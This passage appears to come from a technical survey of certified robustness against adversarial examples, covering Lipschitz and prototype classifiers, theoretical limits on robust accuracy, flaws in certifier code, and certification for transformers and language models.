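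Making L small is not enough by itself. Dividing all the features by ten divides both L and the distances to the prototypes by ten, so the guaranteed radius at the input stays the same. Training has to keep the classes far apart in feature space while keeping L small.

Voráček and Hein's work shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. They built a prototype classifier for CIFAR-10 on LPIPS, a distance that compares images by their features in a fixed neural network and agrees with human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Clean accuracy rose from 49.2% to 80.3%, and the classifier had 40.5% certified accuracy for changes measured in LPIPS. But when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 4/255, only 2% of the images were still classified correctly, and none were at 8/255. The LPIPS certificates were still correct, because these hard-to-see pixel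 changes moved the features outside the certified region.

Khan and colleagues tried to limit the stretch during training. For each image, they drew one nearby point at random and added a penalty if the extractor stretched the distance between the two by more than 0.032. On MNIST, a model with this penalty and a prototype head kept about 53% accuracy under an attack with an l-infinity epsilon of 0.2, while the models without the penalty fell almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the prototype model's clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5% and left the average l2 change an attack needed at 0.194.

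Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not establish a value of L. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, and even this is far too optimistic, because random steps mostly miss the directions in which a network is most sensitive.

We can roughly estimate that dividing the feature-space radius by the target of 0.032 would overstate the safe distance at the input by a factor of 17 or more. This assumes that the extractor is nearly linear over such small steps, so that the squares of its singular values add up to about 0.081² × 3,072, or 20. The extractor outputs only 64 numbers, so it has at most 64 nonzero singular values, and the largest must be at least about 0.56, which is more than 17 times the target.

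An extractor made of 1-Lipschitz layers would solve this problem, since L would then be at most one and the head's certificate would carry over to the image unchanged. But most 1-Lipschitz classifiers already consist of such an extractor with a linear head. Replacing that head with prototypes could make the decisions easier to explain, but the extractor would still have to separate the classes without increasing the distance between any two images.

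## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

An ordinary convolutional network classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. ReLU networks with certified training for an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255 reach only about 55%. If part of this loss comes from the classification problem itself, no better method will recover that part. Several theorems set limits of this kind, but each depends on assumptions about the data.

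### Why a few errors can be close to everything

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a problem with a known solution. In 500 dimensions, class A is a sphere of radius 1 and class B is a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin. A sphere of radius 1.15 separates them. A ReLU network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By contrast, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

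A typical coordinate of a point on the inner sphere is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size, as with the random steps described earlier. So nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call north. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the sphere and all its errors form a cap around the north pole. The cap must extend down to a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, to hold 1% of the points. A typical point near the equator is therefore only about 0.10 from an error.

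The cap is the best case. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how slowly a set of a given size can grow as its surroundings are added to it, shows that errors arranged in any other way are closer on average. In d dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the function from the section on smoothing. To double the distance from 0.10, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were all close to this limit. Their theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives an explicit bound, which is 0.19 for a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions.

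Under this result, a network on the spheres becomes more robust by becoming more accurate, so it does not have to trade one for the other. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so no point can be near one. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. It learned a perfect boundary when given fresh data at every step. Trained on only a million examples, it had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but its ellipsoid had the wrong width along more than half of its axes, and it still had adversarial examples.

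Similar inequalities apply to untrained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses one to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but this does not show that the examples remain after training.

### Limits for data that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a limit for images, treated as points in a cube with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's images anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. Call an image safe if the classifier gets it right and the boundary is more than epsilon away in the l2 norm. The share of the class's images that are safe is at most

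U · Φ(−2.5 · epsilon).

If the images are spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2. At an epsilon of 1, at most 1.2% of them are safe, whatever the number of dimensions. By comparison, the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10 is 55 units long. (The paper also gives a simplified formula, but its exponent contains 2π instead of π, which makes the limit too strict.)

Real images may have an enormous U. If a class fills a smaller cube in which each pixel value uses only half its range, U is 2³⁰⁷² in 3,072 dimensions. The limit is then vacuous until epsilon reaches about 26, which is far larger than any benchmark uses. The same formula holds for the l-infinity norm, and at an epsilon of 8/255 it is vacuous for any U above about 2.1.

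Shafahi and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions is not the cause by itself. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but it also doubles every l2 distance between digits and the l2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier. When they compared MNIST enlarged this way with CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same number of dimensions, the CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, even with adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10 images being more spread out. That may be right, but training that works less well on photographs would produce the same result, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

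Gilmer and colleagues found that errors on MNIST could be much farther from typical digits than an ordinary network's errors are. They constructed a set containing 1% of the digits. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, while the average distance to the nearest error of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate was 1.3. So no theorem based on the error rate alone could explain why that network's errors were so close.

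### Robust classifiers need concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. The safe part of a class's region is what remains after removing a layer of thickness epsilon along the boundary. In high dimensions, that layer contains almost all the volume. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 0.01. A classifier can therefore be robust on most images of a class only if those images are concentrated in a tiny part of the space. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images probably are concentrated in this way, since people recognise them reliably despite small changes.

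Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small sets that are far enough apart. Concentration in small sets is not enough on its own, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place.

One of their examples is on a sphere, the setting of the earlier limits. Class A lies within 0.1 radians of the north pole, with every angle up to 0.1 equally likely, and class B is spread evenly over the rest. The density of class A grows without bound near the pole, so the limit proved by Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of class B lies near the equator. A flat cut at 0.5 radians from the pole therefore misclassifies almost no class B points and keeps every class A point at least 0.4 radians from the boundary, measured along the sphere.

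This existence proof doesn't give a way to find the classifier, so Pal and colleagues construct one for a special case, in which each class lies near its own line, plane or higher-dimensional flat subspace through the origin. Their classifier reconstructs an input from a few training examples and takes a vote among their labels. To choose these examples, it uses the polyhedron of all points whose inner product with every training example is between −1 and 1. Each face of the polyhedron corresponds to a training example. The classifier multiplies the input by a constant, finds the point of the polyhedron closest to the result, and uses the examples whose faces contain that point.

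For example, take one training example of class A at (1, 0) and one of class B at (0, 1). The polyhedron is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). If the constant is 2, the input (1, 0.2) becomes (2, 0.4), and the closest point of the square is (1, 0.4), on the right side, which belongs to the class A example.

The same side is closest for every input whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the certificate covers this whole strip. The strip's nearest edge is 0.3 from the input, which limits the l2 radius to 0.3. But the strip extends infinitely to the right, so the certificate also covers a change of length 10 in that direction.

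On MNIST digits scaled to length 1, Pal and colleagues found changes that their method certifies but that fool a smoothed classifier. When these changes had an l2 size of about 0.4, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. The test favours their method, because they attacked only within regions that it certifies. Smoothing certifies some other changes that their method does not. Pal and colleagues also assume that the training examples are clean and lie exactly on the subspaces, which may not hold for real datasets.

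### Are the classes far enough apart?

If two images of different classes are less than twice epsilon apart, no classifier can be correct and robust at both, because the balls of radius epsilon around them overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured this separation and found that on common image datasets, examples of different classes are farther apart than twice the usual epsilon.

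The paper proves that separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose that images of class A and class B are always at least 2r apart. One score that works is

(distance to the nearest class B image − distance to the nearest class A image) / 2r.

As with prototypes, the triangle inequality implies that the score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. At a class A image, the distance to the nearest class A image is zero and the distance to the nearest class B image is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1 and can't reach zero until the input has moved by r. The same holds for class B with the signs reversed, so the classifier is correct everywhere within r of every image.

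But using this formula requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, including future test images. With training images alone, the formula gives an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which has the same weakness on photographs as prototype classifiers that compare raw pixels.

The separation also concerns only the images in the datasets, and new images could fall between them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a limit on certified accuracy from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. This error is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. Requiring one answer throughout a ball around each image can raise it, because the ball may include images that are more likely to belong to another class. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate a maximum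 certified accuracy of 67.49%. They compare this with 53.89% achieved in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023, which would mean that certified training is already close to its limit.

This figure may be wrong. Those certified accuracies are typical of an l-infinity epsilon of 2/255, since results at 8/255 are much lower. If the limit is for 2/255, it should apply to every classifier, with or without a certificate. But adversarially trained networks have about 79% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, and the best one reported above has 75% even at 8/255. Either AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for about 12 of every 100 images at 2/255, or the calculation overstates the ambiguity. The latter seems more likely, because estimating how classes overlap requires assumptions about images that no dataset contains.

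### How many weights a smooth fit requires

Even if a robust classifier exists, a network may be too small to represent it. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider a model with p weights that fits n training examples with d inputs each. If the labels contain random noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise level allows without memorising, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

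√(nd/p).

The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that a given one fits the noise. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. Because such a function is so flat, the chance that it fits the noise in n examples is only about e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants. A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

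CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With 1.5 million weights, the Lipschitz constant would be on the order of 10, and reducing it to about 1 would take about 154 million weights. Fitting the 50,000 labels with no limit on the Lipschitz constant takes only about 50,000 weights, so requiring smoothness multiplies the number of weights needed by about 3,072, the number of values in each image.

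These figures show how the requirement grows, but they are not proven limits for CIFAR-10. According to *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), the original theorem multiplies the square root by τ/512 and divides it by logarithmic terms, where τ is how far the model's training error falls below the noise level. If τ is 0.1, the theorem requires at least 1.3 million training examples, far more than CIFAR-10 has.

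The theorem assumes noisy labels. If a smooth function of the image determines the label, there is no noise to memorise, and the theorem sets no limit. It also assumes isoperimetry, which is doubtful for photographs, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data without it. If the relevant d is the number of directions in which images vary, it could be far below the number of pixel values. One estimate for CIFAR-10 is 28, which would reduce nd to 1.4 million, less than the number of weights in most networks in use.

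### How much data robust learning requires

That estimate comes from Prach and Lampert (2024), who argue in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the main obstacle is a shortage of training data. They begin with an artificial problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists but is almost impossible to learn. Each input has many large coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate also gives the class.

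A linear classifier that uses only the tiny coordinate is always right, but a small change to the input can erase that coordinate. A robust classifier therefore has to apply the rule that determines the label from the large coordinates. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, and because the rule is arbitrary, they give no information about the rest. Prach and Lampert prove that any learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over all possible rules.

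CIFAR-10 has something like the tiny coordinate, although real classes don't follow arbitrary rules. Prach and Lampert ordered the directions in the image space by how much the images vary along them. The weakest 2,560 of the 3,072 directions account for only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only those directions had 85% test accuracy. When they kept these and the 16 strongest directions and removed the rest, an ordinary network had 86% accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 35% of test images, compared with 62% when it was given all directions.

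One experiment measured the effect of data by training 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Networks with fewer images made proportionally more passes through them, so every network had the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points at an l2 radius of 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less. With long training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one performed about equally well.

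At this rate, going from 62% to 90% would take between five and six doublings, or about 2.4 million images. It would probably take more, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and they already do on MNIST. With up to a million generated images, the trend continued at first, but the gains later shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. Lower image quality may also have contributed.

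A nearest-neighbour classifier would need far more data. Prach and Lampert estimate that the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical test image to have a training image within an l2 distance of about 1.

### Dividing up the gap

None of these results shows that the loss is unavoidable at the epsilons used in benchmarks. At an l2 radius of 36/255, Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz convolutional network certified 93% of its training images and 62% of test images. Roughly speaking, only 7 of the 38 percentage points missing on test images are also missing on training images, and the other 31 come from the network's failure to generalize.

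Neither network size nor the Lipschitz certificate explains most of those 31 points, because both also apply to the training images. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network, trained with a different loss and without random alterations of the images, certified nearly the whole training set even at a radius of 1. Prach and Lampert caution that this shows the network has enough capacity for 50,000 images, not for every image that might occur, and larger training sets may need larger networks. Some of the 31 points could also come from ambiguous images, since a network can memorise the label of an ambiguous training image but can't reliably predict the label of a new one.

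A 1-Lipschitz network can generalise well when it is not also trained to be robust. Prach and Lampert trained one such design with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, while the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. No setting they tried gave both good generalisation and robustness.

The proof method matters more at an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The best accuracy under AutoAttack reported above is 75.3%, and the best certified accuracy is 40.4%. A limit in the data would restrict both figures, so it can't explain the 35-point difference. Without extra data, the adversarial training method DyART reaches 54.7% under AutoAttack, 14 points above the best certified accuracy. These 14 points are the accuracy lost by requiring a proof, plus any adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. The other 21 points come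 mainly from generated data and larger networks.

The best evidence on whether accuracy on attacked images can rise above 75% is the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which suggests that people would recognise about 90% of them. If that estimate is right, better training could still recover about 15 points, and only the last 10 would be lost because of the data itself.

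## What does a certificate leave uncovered?

Even if a classifier had a certificate for every test image, its users would still face risks. Each certificate guarantees only that changes up to a stated size in a stated norm won't alter the prediction, which may still be wrong.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but calculating it requires labelled images. The user of a deployed classifier has no labels and sees only a prediction and a radius. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness therefore does not yet amount to security. The certificate guarantees only that every input within the radius gets the same prediction. Papers usually describe the radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, but the input that the classifier received may itself be an adversarial example.

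Suppose a clean image lies 0.1 from a flat boundary, and an attacker moves it 0.4 straight across the boundary. The altered image is now 0.3 from the boundary on the wrong side. If the certificates are exact, the altered image's certified radius is three times that of the clean image.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't show whether someone has tampered with an input. They fear that organisations will hear the word "guarantee" and drop other safeguards, which would make certification "security theater". They also want to restrict certificates to trusted users, because an attacker can learn from a radius where adversarial examples can't be.

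A certificate does help if the size of the attack is limited. Suppose that no attacker can change an input by more than epsilon, and that the received input has a certified radius of at least epsilon. The original input is then inside the certified ball, so the classifier gives both inputs the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, as Cullen and colleagues point out, but then the classifier would have made the same mistake on the original. In the example, a system that required a radius of 0.4 would have refused the altered image.

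Zhang and colleagues use this principle to build detectors that reject inputs with small margins. When the classifier is SortNet, whose Lipschitz constant is known, they can prove that the detector rejects every successful attack up to the declared size. For ordinary networks, they have to estimate the constant near each input. On CIFAR-10, their detectors for VGG16, an ordinary network, rejected all the successful attacks in the tests, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them. The detectors also reject clean images that lie near the boundary. At an l2 epsilon of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images, and 32.2% after the classifier was adversarially trained.

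### When a small change alters the meaning

Pixel distance is a poor guide to which changes a certificate should cover, just as it was a poor basis for classifying photographs with the prototype classifiers. Suppose the top of a handwritten 4 is almost closed, and turning two black pixels white makes it a 9. This change has an l2 length of √2, or about 1.41, which is within the radius of 1.58 at which researchers often certify MNIST classifiers. If the original 4 has a certificate at that radius, the classifier is guaranteed to label the new 9 as a 4.

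Many harmless changes are outside the certified ball. If a vertical stroke is 20 pixels tall and two wide, moving it one pixel to the side turns 20 pixels on and 20 off, a change of length 6.3. Adding 0.1 to the brightness of all 784 pixels is a change of length 2.8. A radius large enough to cover either change would also cover the change that turns the 4 into a 9. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 suggest that this conflict already affects a standard benchmark.

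A larger certified radius is therefore not always an improvement. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because all or none of the other clean images might lie within that distance. They ask researchers to put radii in context for each dataset and to cover changes such as rotations, which norm balls usually miss.

A certificate in one norm can also miss changes that are small in another. An l-infinity certificate at 8/255 covers a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image at once, but not a change of 9/255 to a single value, which is only about a fiftieth as long in the l2 norm. Cullen and colleagues therefore want certificates suited to the expected threat, and ways to combine several kinds of certificate.

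They also ask for fair comparisons of running time and memory across methods. VNN-COMP provides these for verifiers, but not for smoothing or Lipschitz networks. Their other requests include more varied test data, certificates for systems other than classifiers, and open, audited code. They anticipate the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that partial protection may make users complacent. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with cases where certificates led users to neglect other defences.

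### Proofs about real numbers

The evidence for auditing code is stronger. A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the program that computes it usually rounds them and may contain bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examined the published code for GloRo, the Lipschitz method with an "abstain" class, and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

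In one demonstration, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This rescaling leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, so its robustness should stay the same. But after the rescaling, the GloRo code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy could be at most about 13%.

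The error was in the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. An estimate that is too small makes the certified radius too large. The GloRo code estimates a layer's constant by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Multiply v by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat the second step, so that v turns towards the direction that M stretches most.
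4. Report how much M stretches the final v.

Even without a bug, this method can't give a safe bound, because M stretches every vector by at most its largest factor and the estimate therefore approaches the true constant from below. Suppose M multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 0.9, and v starts with equal coordinates. The estimate is 0.962 after one multiplication and 0.990 after five, while the true constant is 1. If ten such layers each had an estimate of 0.962, the product of the estimates would be 0.68 instead of 1, and the certified radius would be 48% too large.

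In the MNIST demonstration, however, the cause was a bug in the rescaling step. The code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are tiny, the true length can be smaller than 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks at every step, and the estimate shrinks with it.

Another bug caused any input whose scores were all equal to be certified at every epsilon, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. Third, rounding could reduce the Lipschitz constant of a network with very small weights to zero.

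Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. Their program uses exact fractions and replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. In the example with factors of 1 and 0.9, Gram iteration's estimates start at 1.35, then fall to 1.13, 1.05 and 1.01.

The verified program gave nearly the same results as the GloRo code on networks trained in the usual way. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of predictions, and the GloRo code certified 95.76%. There is no sign in these tests that the flaws greatly inflated ordinary results, so they matter most when someone supplies a misleading model or input.

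Exact arithmetic is slow for larger inputs. Computing the constants for a small CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 (about 36/255) was only 36%. The proof also applies to a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. This could matter more for LipNeXt. Brau and colleagues note that it uses reduced precision during training, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic throughout the process.

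### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add a more basic problem. Their attention layers process a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or image patches), each represented by a vector. For each token, the layer outputs a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between the tokens' vectors, so the input affects both the values being averaged and their weights.

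Take three tokens with the single values 0, a and −a, and leave out the layer's learned weights. At the first token all the products are zero, so the three tokens get equal weight and the output is 0. Raising the first value slightly shifts weight from −a towards a. The output then rises at a rate of

(2a² + 1)/3.

This is 67 when a is 10 and 6,667 when a is 100. Because a can be as large as we like, no finite constant covers every input.

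Dot-product attention, a standard part of transformers, has a finite Lipschitz constant only if its inputs stay within a fixed range, and even then the constant may be too large to give useful certificates. Layer normalisation, another standard part, can also magnify changes enormously when the values it rescales are nearly equal. Designers can replace both parts. One version of attention uses squared distances between tokens instead of products and has a finite constant without limiting the inputs, though its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

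Other methods don't need a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Smoothing can use a transformer as its base classifier, and VNN-COMP verifiers have proved properties of very small vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses bound propagation to certify that a skill has been removed from a standard transformer or preserved in it, throughout a ball around its embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens).

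### Counting edits to a text

A certificate for a ball around an embedding guarantees little about changes to the text itself. The ball around the vector for "good" may contain no other word's vector, so the certificate may not cover even one typing error. Edits can also change a text's length, while the l2 and l-infinity norms only compare lists of the same length.

Researchers often instead use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It has the same weakness as a norm. Changing "The film is now good" to "The film is not good" takes one replacement and reverses the meaning, while a harmless paraphrase may take dozens of edits.

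*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents text classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz in Levenshtein distance. The classifier turns each character into a vector, so one edit adds, removes or replaces a vector, and the size of the vectors limits the edit's effect. Each later layer can magnify this effect by at most a known factor, and the classifier divides its output by that factor. If one edit can change the margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.6 guarantees that the prediction stays the same under any two edits.

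Their networks were small, with a single convolutional layer over individual characters. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Task | Clean | Correct after every single edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
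| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

The third column is exact because a text has a finite number of possible single edits, up to about 86,000 in AG-News, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried them all. The certificate misses 23 of the 62 percentage points of true robustness on AG-News, but it takes about a hundredth of a second, while trying every edit takes 29 seconds. With two edits, the number of possible texts can reach billions.

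The Lipschitz constraint also lowers clean accuracy. On a validation set from SST-2, networks without it reached 86% to 89%, while constrained ones reached 63% to 67%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues see three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and transformers that read single characters tend to perform poorly. Most transformers therefore use a tokenizer to group characters into tokens, but nobody has a Lipschitz bound for that step.

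### Certificates for language models

Smoothing avoids these obstacles because it treats the model as a black box. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random elements from a text, classifies many shortened copies and takes a vote. If the classifier deletes each element with probability p, all traces of r edits disappear from a copy with probability at least pʳ. When the winning class has a share μ of the votes, its share after r edits is therefore at least

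μ − 1 + pʳ.

With a deletion probability p of 0.9 and a vote share μ of 0.99, this bound stays above one half for up to six edits, and even a unanimous vote does not raise that limit. Deleting 99% of the elements raises it to 68 edits but leaves only about one element in a hundred as input to the model. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the approach to text classification, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses an edit-distance certificate from this line of work.

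Longer texts usually remain recognisable after more deletions, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the text's length. It reports that, on four language tasks, the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that would correspond to only about five extra edits. Such a text has about ten million possible single replacements, so each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by a factor in the millions.

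*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to large language models, on tasks that include text classification and mathematical word problems. The method makes copies of the input, each keeping a random selection of words and replacing the others with similar ones. It discards copies whose meaning has drifted and takes a vote over the model's answers to the rest. The certificates cover up to a certain number of replaced words, but not insertions or deletions.

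If the method keeps four of 20 words and an attacker has changed two, the selection includes at least one changed word with probability 0.37. With two classes, the winner therefore needs more than 87% of the votes for a certificate. Wang and colleagues relax this requirement by multiplying the 0.37 by a stability factor between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the value chosen for that factor.

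The method replaces unselected words with synonyms, so an attacker's change to one of those words can still affect which synonym is chosen and, through it, the result. Replacing the words with blanks would prevent this. A language model also shortens the text to its most important words before certification, and the radius counts changes to this shortened text. An edit to the original might change which words the model keeps, much as an altered image could change the choice of noise level in adaptive smoothing.

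Some guarantees for language models don't cover the worst case. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance on varied versions of a prompt up to a permitted failure rate, such as 10%. It certifies unmodified models to a limited extent on some tasks, and a correction called debiasing substantially raises the share of certified examples. This kind of guarantee suits accidental variation in wording but gives little protection against an attacker, who can search for a version among the permitted failures.
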